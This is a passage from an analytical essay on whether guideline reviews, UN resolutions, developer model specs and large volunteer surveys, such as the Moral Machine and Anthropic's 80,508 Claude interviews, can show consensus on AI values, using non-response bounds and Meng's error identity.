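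Even with well-drawn categories, counting the documents that mention a value doesn't show how many endorse it or treat it as a priority. In the school guidance, 86% of documents mention equity of access to AI, but only 42% address rural or underserved districts, and 14% address tribal or Indigenous communities. Memon and colleagues acknowledge that their yes-or-no coding does not capture depth, specificity or attitude. A document that mentioned equity only to dismiss it would still have been coded as a yes.

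Coders could record an issuer's attitude as well. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) instruct a language model to score each activity it finds in a policy document from 1 (for example, strong opposition) to 5 (strong encouragement). They did not test how accurately the model does this. Priority is harder to code, because guidelines seldom rank their principles.

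### Language models as coders

Researchers in 2026 often use language models for some of the reading, which makes it practical to code hundreds of documents in detail. *Wording Matters* (2026) examines 694 policies on generative AI in education for nine kinds of rule, such as a prohibition or a requirement for the instructor's approval. A rule is closer to a position than a mention of a topic is. Three AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra labelled passages, a fourth verified the labels and a fifth settled disputes. They produced 11,017 excerpts. On the 320 that a researcher checked, the agents had an F1 score, a common measure of labelling accuracy, of 97.9%.

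That is an excellent result, but checking excerpts can only show whether the agents correctly labelled what they found. People would have had to read many complete policies to learn what the agents had missed, which the researchers considered too expensive. This is a serious gap when counting mentions, because one missed passage can change a policy's answer from yes to no.

Memon and colleagues instead used a model to check human coding. Two researchers independently answered 30 questions about each of the 36 documents. They agreed on 86.3% of the 1,080 answers and settled the rest by discussion. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 then answered the same questions, and 145 of its answers differed from theirs. The researchers rechecked these and decided the model was right in 60 cases. For example, both had recorded that Delaware's guidance did not discuss deepfakes, but the model found a passage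 about using AI to manipulate media and impersonate people. So at least 5.6% of the answers the two researchers had settled on were wrong. Jobin and colleagues had one person read all 84 documents, and their counts probably contain similar mistakes.

Other teams have added different safeguards:

- For *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), a study of AI policies at Australian universities, the main coder worked with an AI agent. A second coder used no AI and could not see the first one's verdicts, so a disagreement might show where the agent had led the first coder astray.
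- The researchers behind *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) used models for 471 of 587 legal provisions. Two researchers had to validate every record with a low-confidence flag, which helps only if the flags fall on the records that are actually wrong.
- *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), for which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 coded 49 governance documents, includes the prompts and settings so that others can repeat the work.

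Repeating the work with a different model may give a different answer. Semitsu and colleagues had five models score the similarity of pairs of AI safety documents on 15 subjects, from 0 to 5, and the scores varied substantially between models. On the two pairs that three human experts also scored, the models differed from the experts by 1 to 2 points on average, while the experts mostly stayed within about a point of one another. All five were open models, weaker than the best now available, so the gap may have narrowed. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, also warn that people who score policies with commercial models can rarely see the value judgements built into those models.

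Galton's problem could recur here. If most reviewers use the same two or three models, their reviews will share those models' misreadings, so agreement between the reviews will be weaker evidence than it looks.

### What the counts are good for

Repetition is better evidence when the issuers have reasons to disagree, because opponents are less likely to copy from each other. The Jobin collection includes Google and Microsoft, but also a global federation of trade unions and several data protection authorities. If these issuers all mention a principle, we can at least conclude that none of them wants to be seen leaving it out. Schiff, Laas and colleagues (2022), in *Global AI Ethics Documents*, find the similarities across sectors and regions "noteworthy". They also cite other researchers who call the consensus "fragile", and they worry that people in poorer regions may have no real voice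 in it.

Vague principles may also be useful in themselves. Medical students learn to "do no harm", which is obvious and too broad to settle whether a doctor may help a patient to die. According to one philosophical defence of AI principles, which starts from this example, principles help people write more exact rules and also shape how members of a profession think. Doctors used to assume that "doctor knows best", and the principle of respect for patients' autonomy helped to change that. Principles can shape thinking in this way as long as people keep discussing them, and it matters little how many there are or how exact they are. On this view, a mention count usefully measures how widely a vocabulary has spread. Critics object that companies can use the vocabulary to look trustworthy and put off regulation, which they call "ethics washing". The defence acknowledges this as a serious concern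 and recommends principles only alongside binding rules.

Publishers can be the right group to study. Schiff and colleagues value ethics documents partly because they show how powerful organisations imagine AI's effects and intend to shape them. A study whose target population is the institutions with the most power over AI does not need to include the public. A researcher could list the twenty companies that train the largest models, look for a published position from each, and record what each commits to. The sampling frame would then be a list of organisations instead of whatever documents a search turned up, and the researcher could report how many of the twenty had published nothing.

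## What can be inferred from silence?

Suppose eight of those twenty companies published nothing. Their silence wouldn't show whether they reject what the other twelve endorse. They may disagree, but they may also agree and think the point too obvious to write down, or fear that critics will hold them to whatever they promise, or employ nobody whose job is to write such documents.

There are four kinds of silence in the evidence on AI values, and one is an institution publishing nothing. They differ in their likely explanations and in the evidence that could show which explanation is right.

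| Silence | What might explain it | What could help to tell |
|---|---|---|
| An institution publishes no guideline | It lacks staff or money, does not care, fears being held to its word, considers the matter settled by law, or disagrees | Its internal rules and contracts, the laws it works under, its reply to a direct question |
| A guideline omits a principle | The writers took it for granted, thought it irrelevant to their readers, feared a dispute over it, lacked the expertise to cover it, or opposed it | Drafts, minutes, the issuer's other publications |
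| A person does not answer, or says "don't know" | They never saw the question, had no time, had no opinion, saw nothing to add, distrusted the pollster, or held an unpopular view | Whether they skipped one question or the whole survey, and what they say if someone asks again |
| A state lets a text pass without objecting | It supports the text, does not care, lacks the diplomats to follow the talks, fears isolation, or has objections too weak to be worth a vote | Lists of sponsors, explanations of position, votes on similar texts |

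The likely reason for silence varies from case to case. Corrêa and colleagues found that most of the documents they reviewed came from countries that develop AI, while countries that mainly use it published few. A government that buys its AI systems from abroad has less reason to write principles for developers, so its silence is weak evidence of dissent. In a survey, someone who skips only one of twenty questions probably has a reason related to that question. Someone who never answers the phone hasn't heard any of the questions, although people who avoid pollsters may still hold different views from those who don't.

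### How far could the silent change the result?

The economist Charles Manski has worked out what researchers can learn from a survey when they assume nothing about the people missing from it. His *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) gives the general result, and the version for a yes-or-no question needs only a little algebra.

Researchers select people at random and ask whether they support a rule. Let *r* be the share who respond and *p* the share of respondents who agree. Let *q* be the share of non-respondents who would have agreed if they had answered. Agreement in the whole population is then

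*rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*

The survey gives *r* and *p*, but *q* could be anything from 0 to 1. If none of the silent agree, agreement in the population is *rp*. If all of them agree, it is *rp* + (1 − *r*). These are the *bounds*, the lowest and highest population figures that fit the data when researchers assume nothing about the silent.

If 10% respond and 80% of them agree, the bounds on agreement in the whole population are 8% and 98%. The data would fit a population in which fewer than one in ten people support the rule, though the headline would probably be that four in five do. The distance between the bounds is 1 − *r*, the share who did not respond. Here that is 90 points, and a larger sample with the same response rate would not reduce it.

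*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) examines a *New York Times* and Siena College poll from the 2024 US presidential campaign. Callers tried to reach more than 113,000 registered voters, and 1,532 responded, or about 1.4%. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54% preferred Donald Trump to Joe Biden. The pollsters reported a margin of sampling error of 2.8 points. But if nothing is assumed about the people who didn't respond, Trump's share could be anywhere from under 1% to over 99%. Dominitz and Manski want pollsters to publish a "total margin of error" that also covers non-response, which their formula puts at about 49 points for this poll.

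The 54% also depends on how the analyst treats people who say "don't know". One respondent in ten said that or refused to choose. Dropping these people, which is standard practice, raised Trump's share from 49% to 54%. A survey on AI values could produce a majority in the same way, and more easily, since people are less likely to have a settled opinion on rules for chatbots than on who should be president.

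Past elections rule out the possibility that 99% of American voters preferred Biden, but the bounds are still useful because they separate what the data show from what the researcher has assumed. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

Researchers can also choose an assumption somewhere in the middle. In the example with 10% responding, they might assume that agreement among the silent is within 20 points of the 80% among respondents, so between 60% and 100%. The range for the population then narrows to between 62% and 98%. They could also work backwards from the claim that a majority of the population supports the rule, which requires at least 47% of the silent to agree. Stating this requirement makes it easier for critics to argue about whether it is likely to be met.

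Without any assumption about how nonrespondents would have answered, showing consensus by a high standard requires a very high response rate. If 90% of respondents agree and the cut-off is 75%, at least 83% of the people selected must respond before the lower bound on agreement reaches the cut-off, and few surveys achieve that rate.

The problem is worse for reviews of guidelines because no one knows *r*. If the target population is every organisation that builds or uses AI, the published guidelines cover a tiny share of it, so the bounds are close to 0% and 100%.

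### Why so few guidelines mention solidarity

The bounds can be calculated if the claim is only about the 84 documents in the Jobin review. Six of them mention solidarity. If a mention counts as a response and all six issuers favour solidarity, support among the 84 is between 7% and 100%.

Jobin and colleagues counted documents under solidarity if they referred to solidarity, social security or cohesion. Most of these references were about jobs. Some documents call for a strong social safety net, or for sharing the benefits of AI so that it does not threaten social cohesion. They also found a warning that collecting data with a focus on individuals may encourage "radical individualism".

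The other 78 documents may have left out solidarity for ordinary reasons. Twenty-four of the 84 documents address the issuer's own members or employees, and a software company writing for its engineers has little reason to discuss unemployment benefits. Other documents may have made a similar point under justice and fairness, or under beneficence, since many of them say that everyone should share in the benefits of AI. Or the writers may not have thought of it. Jobin and colleagues suggest that solidarity may be "flying under the radar" of the mainstream debate. The count supports this claim about attention reasonably well, because guidelines list what their writers considered worth including, but it gives almost no support to the claim that the 78 issuers oppose solidarity.

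Even the 7% isn't a secure minimum, because a document can mention a value without endorsing it. Of the 84 documents in the same review, 28 mention trust, and most of those call for trust in AI or its developers. But one explicitly warns against excessive trust in AI, and Jobin and colleagues note that a few suggest trust could reduce scrutiny of the companies that make AI. Support for building public trust could therefore be lower than 28 of 84.

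The six documents on solidarity seem more favorable to that principle, but they support different things. Someone could accept the warning about individualism and still oppose a larger welfare state. The secure minimum for any one of these policies would therefore be lower than 7%, and finding it would mean rereading the six documents and recording what each one recommends.

### The argument over climate abstracts

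The best-known attempt to measure agreement in a literature where most abstracts state no position comes from climate science. *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook et al., 2013) examined 11,944 abstracts of papers published between 1991 and 2011. Volunteers rated whether each abstract endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming. Of these abstracts, 32.6% endorsed it, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% expressed uncertainty and 66.4% took no position.

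The study's famous figure of 97.1% is the share of endorsements among the abstracts that took a position. For the full set, Manski's bounds are 32.6% if all the silent abstracts count as failing to endorse and 99.0% if they all count as endorsing.

Cook and colleagues then emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers based on the full text, a step that reviewers of AI guidelines could copy. The 1,200 who replied gave usable ratings of 2,142 papers. They rated 54% of the papers with silent abstracts as endorsing the consensus. Some papers with silent abstracts also rejected it. Across all 2,142 papers, the volunteers had counted 12 rejections and the authors counted 39. Endorsements rose from 791 to 1,342, so they still made up 97.2% of the papers that took a position.

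The authors' ratings are good evidence that leaving out the abstracts that stated no position did not distort the result much. The evidence is incomplete because 86% of the authors did not reply, and those who did may have differed from the rest. The volunteers who rated the abstracts worked through Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate scepticism, and the study acknowledges that their own views may have affected their ratings. But the authors' ratings suggest that, if anything, the volunteers recorded too few endorsements.

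The economist Richard Tol accepts that the consensus is probably correct but criticized how the study measured it. In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (2014), he argued that the sample was unrepresentative, contained many irrelevant papers and was of low quality. His re-analysis lowered the consensus to 91%. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014) answered in *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* that this figure depended on turning 293 abstracts with no position into rejections. In *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016), Tol objected that the study left many abstracts unaccounted for and did not explain how it had kept the raters independent of one another. He also calculated endorsement with the silent abstracts included in the total, which lowered it to about a third.

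Skuce (2017), in *Does it matter if the consensus on anthropogenic global warming is 97%*, describes other critics who went further in both directions. One group counted only abstracts that explicitly attribute most of the warming to humans, and arrived at 0.3%. The geologist James Powell counted every paper without an explicit rejection as an endorsement, and arrived at 99.99%. Skuce, who worked on the original study, objects that Powell assumes the near-universal agreement he sets out to measure, and misses papers that reject the consensus only by implication.

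Skuce and his co-authors tested the opposite assumption, that silence means doubt, by rating 331 recent abstracts from two geology journals for their position on plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates. No abstract rejected the theory or explicitly endorsed it. Ninety-five endorsed it by implication, for instance by mentioning sea-floor spreading without questioning it. The other 236 took no position. Counting those 236 as doubters would put support for plate tectonics at 29%, an absurd figure for the basic framework of modern geology. Geologists leave the theory out of abstracts because their readers take it for granted or because the paper is about something else.

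Some AI guidelines may likewise omit a principle because their readers take it for granted. A guideline for hospital software might omit "do no harm" because doctors hardly need to hear it. But researchers know why geologists are silent from other evidence, such as textbooks and the rest of the discipline's work. Direct surveys of climate scientists also find that 90% to 100% of those with relevant expertise accept the consensus. Jobin and colleagues had only the texts, and did not ask the issuers of the 78 documents what they thought of solidarity. An omission from a guideline is also somewhat more likely to reflect a low priority than an omission from an abstract, because a guideline is meant to set out its issuer's values, while an abstract reports the result of a study.

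### When states adopt a text without a vote

Diplomats can adopt a resolution without a vote if no state objects. The United Nations General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI this way in March 2024. The resolution promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and respect for human rights. According to Mishra (2024), in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, the United States drafted it and more than 120 other states backed it.

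Many people took the UN's adoption of an AI resolution without a vote as proof of worldwide agreement. *The UN adopts a resolution* (Associated Press, 2024) said this meant the text had the support of all 193 members. *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (DW, 2024) quoted the US ambassador as saying that all 193 had "spoken in one voice". The article itself referred to a "unanimous vote", although no vote was held.

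*How Decisions are Made at the UN*, the United Nations' guide for students who simulate its meetings, distinguishes consensus from unanimity and notes that states joining a consensus may still have reservations. Consensus means only that no state objected to the text strongly enough to demand a vote. The General Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions this way, so adoption by consensus does not show that a text is especially popular.

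A companion guide, the United Nations' *Action Phase*, lists reasons governments prefer consensus. Some have no strong view, and others want to avoid pressure or recriminations over how they vote. A government may even have "considerable objections" and go along because the great majority wants the text. A single formal objection can block consensus, but a delegation that holds out becomes isolated. If it forces a vote, it will probably lose, and may also lose concessions it won in negotiations.

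Co-sponsorship is better evidence, because a state has to sign a form, and the guide describes signing as giving a resolution strong support. The Associated Press counted 123 co-sponsors besides the United States, which makes 124 of 193 states, or 64%. The other 69 states did not object, and their reasons could be any of those in the guide. If signing is a reliable sign of support, then between 64% and 100% of states supported the 2024 resolution. That range is narrow compared with most opinion polls, and it would justify saying that most governments supported the text.

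Later events showed that consensus can hide important reservations. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular international dialogue on governing it, again without a vote. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), said the consensus reflected "broad support". But according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries, warned other states not to mistake the bloc's flexibility in the negotiations for a compromise on its core priorities. The United States could have demanded a vote on the AI text but did not. At the same meeting, it demanded one on a different resolution and cast the only vote against it.

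Six months later, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, the United States did ask for a recorded vote. Its representative registered a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted" and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States may have had the same objection in August without voicing it, changed its mind since then, or disliked the choice of experts. Nobody could have learned of the objection from the consensus in August.

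The recorded vote also has gaps. The three totals add up to 121, which leaves out 72 member states. Some may have been absent, and a state that falls two years behind on its UN contributions can lose its vote. Ukraine abstained but said that it supported the panel and that its concern was an expert Russia had nominated. A reader who saw only the totals might have thought Ukraine was lukewarm about AI governance.

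Votes on more contentious subjects reveal more disagreement. In November 2025, large majorities in the Assembly's First Committee approved two resolutions on the military use of AI, but Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States and Russia were in opposition. Those are two of the countries whose consent would matter most.

### What AI developers have and haven't published

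Three large AI developers have published long statements of how their models should behave. OpenAI first released its *Model Spec* in 2024 and has revised it several times. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. The magazine *THE Journal* reported that Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training.

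The three documents agree that people should be able to oversee and stop AI systems. Microsoft's draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires models to accept shutdown. Anthropic's constitution says that, during the current period of AI development, Claude should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight over its other aims. The *Model Spec* tells OpenAI's models not to pursue goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown.

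If a reviewer's list had ten developers and only these three had published, agreement across the list could be anywhere from 30% to 100%, a range too wide to establish an industry consensus. The number of publishers also depends on how strictly the reviewer defines publishing. By the end of 2025 Google had published short policy guidelines for its Gemini app, and xAI had released some of the standing instructions for its Grok chatbot. Under a strict definition, both companies would still count as silent.

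Companies that publish nothing may still have detailed rules. In August 2025 Reuters described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages on what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed the chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

That case shows why agreement among the companies that publish can't be assumed to hold for the rest. Companies know that journalists, customers and regulators will read what they publish, so they are much less likely to put an embarrassing rule in a public document than in a private one. The public documents will therefore look more alike, and more agreeable, than the full set of rules companies use. The three publishers are also American companies that compete for many of the same customers and can read one another's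 documents. Developers in China work under different laws, including a 2023 regulation that requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

Silence does not mean that a developer rejects human oversight, and most of the silent developers would probably say that they favour it. A reviewer could ask each of them whether its models must accept shutdown, and report which said yes, which said no and which declined to answer.

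## Why can a survey of many thousands of volunteers mislead?

Suppose half of a population supports a rule for AI and half opposes it, and supporters are 1.2 times as likely as opponents to answer a survey about it. For every 100 opponents who answer, 120 supporters do, so 120 out of 220 respondents, or 54.5%, are in favour, however many people answer.

Now suppose the survey has 80,508 answers, the number of interviews in Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude users. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 0.35 points, but the result is wrong by 4.5 points. A simple random sample of 121 people has a standard error of 4.5 points, so the survey's effective sample size is 121. Doubling the number of answers would leave the effective sample size at 121 but shrink the reported margin to 0.24 points.

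### An exact formula for the error

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out what such an error consists of. The identity in Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, can be written as

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

The error is the survey's result minus the true figure for the population.

The first term, *ρ*, is the correlation across the population between whether a person responds and the answer they would give. It is zero if supporters and opponents are equally likely to respond. If supporters are more likely to respond, it is positive and the survey overstates support.

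In the second term, *f* is the share of the population that responded. The term is zero if everyone responds, about 10 if 1% do, and about 100 if one person in ten thousand does.

The third term, *σ*, is the standard deviation of answers in the population, which measures how much people differ. For a yes-or-no question, it is 0.5 when opinion is evenly split, 0.3 when 90% agree, and zero when everyone agrees.

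If the 80,508 answers came from a population of about 8 million, *f* is 1%. About 1.09% of supporters and 0.91% of opponents responded, which makes *ρ* roughly 0.009. Multiplying 0.009 by 10 and by 0.5 gives the error of 4.5 points. Random selection would typically have kept *ρ* to about 0.00035 (one divided by the square root of the population size), which is why a random sample can be accurate even when it is a tiny fraction of the population.

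The formula also shows that a self-selected dataset deserves more trust when it covers most of the population. Meng compares a survey of 1% of the population, with a 60% response rate, to a self-reported dataset covering 80%. The formula's middle term is about 12.9 for the survey and 0.5 for the dataset, so the dataset is more accurate unless its correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. A dataset of 80,508 people could have this advantage in a small city, but it covers only a very small share of the world's population.

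Meng's best-known example is a survey of 2.3 million American voters, about 1% of the electorate, before the 2016 presidential election. *Big Data+Small Bias << Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, retells it with a sample that matches the electorate demographically but in which Trump voters are 0.001 less likely to answer. That difference makes the survey no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. This is a little less surprising than it sounds, because only 1% of voters answer at all, so a gap of a tenth of a percentage point is relatively large. About 0.95% of Trump voters and 1.05% of the others respond, which makes Trump voters roughly a tenth less likely to take part, and an evenly divided electorate appears to give Trump 47.5%. When few people respond, the sample can be substantially unbalanced even if the correlation between how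 people vote and whether they respond is close to zero.

Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". In the 2016 polling data, the actual Trump vote tended to fall further outside the usual confidence interval in states with more voters. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) finds the same pattern in the 2024 election. The errors for Trump stayed within the expected range in small states such as Vermont and Wyoming, but exceeded ten standard errors in states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas. The errors for Kamala Harris were less severe.

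### A test against vaccination records

Researchers can calculate *ρ* only if they know the true answer from another source, which is rare. During the American vaccination campaign of 2021, they had official counts of adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three online surveys with these counts in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*.

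| Survey | How it reached people | Answers | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Invitations in Facebook's news feed | About 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails from the Census Bureau | About 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | An online panel with members recruited by post | About 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

In April the Facebook survey had an effective sample size below 10. Its confidence intervals were too narrow to see on a chart and did not contain the official figure. The smallest survey's intervals contained it in 10 of 11 waves.

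Unlike a survey with an open invitation, all three surveys picked people at random from a list. The bias came from who was on the list and who chose to answer. The Census Bureau, for example, could text or email only the roughly 81% of households for which it had contact details.

Weighting did not fix the problem. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and its weighted sample still underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points. They were also less likely to have had a vaccine, which explains part of the survey's error. But the Census survey weighted by education and race and was still far off. Bradley and colleagues also took one wave of the Axios-Ipsos data and weighted it only by age and gender, much as the Facebook survey did. With those weights, the Axios-Ipsos data overestimated vaccination by 2 points, while the Facebook survey at the time overestimated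 it by 11. They conclude that careful recruitment matters at least as much as weighting.

Small surveys can also be wrong. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two missed the official figure. But *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that in India, too, a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents was less accurate on first vaccine doses than one with 2,700, although both overestimated them.

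The Facebook survey's researchers replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that this was the wrong test for their data, because Meng's framework leaves out sources of error other than biased sampling and cannot show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. They have a point, since a survey that is always 10 points too high would still show changes correctly. But here the error grew over time, so both large surveys exaggerated the rise in vaccination. Their rankings of the states barely matched the official ranking in March (correlations of 0.31 and 0.26, where 1 means an identical order) and matched it fairly well in May (0.78 and 0.74). Someone with only the survey data could not have known which month's ranking to trust.

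### How lopsided would the response have to be?

There is no official count of people's values, so nobody can calculate *ρ* for a survey about AI. Researchers can still work backwards from a result to find how uneven the response would have to be to overturn it.

The effect of unequal response rates is easiest to calculate with odds, the share who agree divided by the share who don't. The odds among respondents equal the odds in the population multiplied by the response rate of those who agree divided by the response rate of those who don't. In the opening example, population odds of 1 times a response ratio of 1.2 give odds of 1.2, or 54.5% agreement. If a survey finds 67% agreement, the odds are about 2, so an evenly split population would produce that result if people who agree were twice as likely to respond. The ratio would have to be 3 for 75% agreement and 9 for 90%.

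The vaccine surveys give some idea of how much response rates can differ. About 60% of American adults had received a first dose by mid-May 2021, but the Facebook survey's estimate was 17 points higher. An error of that size would be expected if vaccinated people were about 2.2 times as likely to respond as unvaccinated people. A similar imbalance could turn an even split on AI into a two-thirds majority, but not into 90% agreement. Near-unanimity is hard to produce through self-selection alone unless taking part depends very strongly on the view in question, so it would be wrong to dismiss every result from volunteers.

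### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories. The site spread through news coverage and social media, so most visitors came because the puzzle, or driverless cars, interested them. Most of those who answered an optional questionnaire about themselves were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

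The visitors most strongly preferred sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues proposed these three preferences as possible building blocks for machine ethics, or at least as topics that policymakers should consider. They also reported that countries fell into three broad clusters with different preferences.

"The Moral Machine Experiment" acknowledged that visitors had selected themselves and warned policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what societies want. It defended the data with a check that reweighted answers to match population characteristics, and noted that its clusters resembled cultural groupings known from other research. The resemblance is decent evidence that the answers reflect something real about countries. It doesn't show that the level of support for any preference is right, because visitors from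 every country could differ from their neighbours in the same direction. Reweighting by traits such as age and education also can't correct for visitors' interest in moral puzzles.

The odds calculation helps separate the stronger findings from the weaker ones. The probability of sparing a young character was 49 percentage points higher than the probability of sparing an old one, with a standard error of 0.08 points, so players chose the young about three times in four. If each decision counts as a vote and the population is in fact evenly split, people who favour the young would have to be about three times as likely to play as people who favour the old. That seems a large difference, although young people did play more. The preference for sparing women over men was much smaller, so a much milder imbalance could have created or hidden it.

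The form of the question also affected the answers, so even a representative sample would not have settled what people want. Each dilemma forced visitors to choose between two groups. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) let people say that the car should treat both groups equally, and found that they overwhelmingly wanted it to ignore gender, age and status. The apparent preference for the young may therefore reflect what people choose when equal treatment is not an option.

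### Anthropic's 80,508 interviews

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports interviews with Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. Anthropic says it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account during one week in December 2025. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Debuts Interviewer Tool to Understand How People Really Use AI* described the invitation as a pop-up that select users would see from 4 December. Either way, people who opened Claude often had more chances to see it. The article doesn't give the number of people who saw the invitation, so readers can't calculate the response rate.

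A version of Claude conducted the interviews. It began with a set question about what AI would do for the person "if you could wave a magic wand". It then asked whether AI had taken a step towards that, and how AI's development might go against the person's vision or values. It adapted its follow-up questions to the answers. Other Claude-based programs then sorted the transcripts into categories and rated each person's attitude to AI from 1 to 7.

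Anthropic says it removed people who did not answer the question about concerns from its survey data. Particle.news' *Anthropic’s 81,000-User Survey Finds AI Users Chase Productivity* reports that filtering reduced 112,846 responses to 80,508, which would mean a loss of 29%. The filter made the remaining group look more worried if people with little to say against AI were more likely to stop before that question, and less worried if people who disliked the interview were more likely to stop.

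Anthropic acknowledges that the interviewees were active users who had found enough value in AI to keep using it, and that asking about hopes first may have encouraged positive answers. The sample mostly leaves out people who tried Claude and gave up, and people who refuse to use AI. The finding that 81% said AI had taken a step towards their vision is plausible for people who still use Claude, since those it disappointed had good reason to leave. It is very weak evidence about the general public, many of whom have never tried Claude.

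The interviewees were also unevenly spread. About 38,000 of them, nearly half, came from North America and Western Europe, where only about a tenth of humanity lives. About 2,000 came from Sub-Saharan Africa. Weighting the regions by population would change the main result very little. Using rough population figures, the share of interviewees who were positive about AI would rise from 67% to about 70%, because those in Africa, Latin America and South Asia were more positive than those in richer regions. But weighting might make the figure less accurate for the world as a whole. Anthropic suggests that its users tend to be early adopters who are excited about new technology. Where few people use Claude, those who do may be especially unlike their neighbours, and weighting would count them more heavily.

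#### What the interviews are good for

The best defence of the study is that it is qualitative research, which tries to find the range of views people hold and why they hold them. A large number of volunteers helps with this. If one willing participant in a thousand holds some view, a study of 1,000 interviews has a 63% chance of including at least one such person, while a study of 80,508 would include about 80. One interviewee in South Korea described confiding in Claude instead of a friend during a strained period and losing the friend. A developer thinking about emotional dependence can learn from that account however unusual it is.

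The categories also seem to make sense to at least some of the people they describe. *anthropic research subject #80,508*, a blog post by a participant, describes the results as unsurprising and largely in line with the participant's own feelings. But identifying a view is different from measuring how common it is, and the survey article reports many percentages.

Anthropic first wrote that 67% of "people" around the world view AI positively. The day after publication, it corrected "people" to "interviewees". The article still describes attitudes as "majority-positive everywhere" because no country fell below 60%. An evenly split country could produce 60% if people with a positive view were 1.5 times as likely to take part, and a company's invitation to talk to its own chatbot could easily have that effect.

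Comparisons between regions can also mislead. In North America, 18% of interviewees worried about governance, compared with 12% in East Asia. Anthropic concludes that the West worries about who owns and controls AI, while East Asia worries more about the personal effects of using it. This would hold for the wider populations if Claude users differed from everyone else in the same way in both places. The vaccine surveys show that we can't assume this, since the same survey ranked American states badly in one month and fairly well two months later.

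Anthropic puts most weight on its finding that hopes and fears about AI tend to occur in the same person, which it calls "light and shade". Interviewees who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Anthropic reasonably argues that the interview format can't fully explain this, because the strength of the link varied from 1.6 to 3 times across the five pairs of benefits and harms it examined. But talkative people mention more of everything, which would strengthen all five links to some extent, and people with mixed feelings may have been especially willing to be interviewed.

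The percentages also depend on the coding rule. In one part of the article, 27% of interviewees are concerned about unreliability, and in another part 37% are. The lower figure comes from answers to the question about concerns, while the higher one counts anyone who discussed the problem substantively at any point. This ten-point gap, from the same transcripts, is far larger than the sampling error for 80,508 people.

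Which hope is most common also depends on how the answers are grouped. "Professional excellence" ranked first, at 19%, but The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* says the most common answer was closer to "give me my life back". That is true only if one combines the categories for managing life, gaining free time and becoming financially independent. The article lists the sample's limitations, but it also calls the study "a census of longing" and says that hearing a pattern across tens of thousands of conversations gives more confidence in it. That confidence is justified for Claude users who like to talk about AI, but Meng's formula shows why it does not automatically extend to anyone else.

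The low percentages can mislead in the other direction, by understating how many people share a concern. Surveillance and privacy came up in 13% of interviews, but many of the other 87% may also mind surveillance, since the question was open and people named what came to mind. Jobs and the economy came up as a concern in 25% of the North American interviews, whereas 64% of Americans counted as worried about job losses when Anthropic asked a sample of the US public directly. The two groups differ, but so do the questions, because the interviewees had to think of the concern themselves.

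People's descriptions of their own behavior can also be inaccurate. In Anthropic (2025), an earlier test of the interviewer on 1,250 professionals from crowdwork platforms, 65% said they mainly used AI to work alongside them rather than to do tasks for them. In Anthropic's records of Claude conversations, that kind of use accounted for 47%. Some of the gap may be real because the samples were different, but people may also prefer to think of themselves as collaborating.

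Anthropic's follow-up, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), is more careful about these limits. It uses the same interviews to study work and notes that willing, active users may be more likely than others to report benefits. Claude inferred people's occupations and career stages from passing remarks, and could determine career stage for only about half of them. The follow-up recommends confirming its findings with structured surveys that ask about these topics directly.

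## How far do panel surveys and expert surveys correct the problem?

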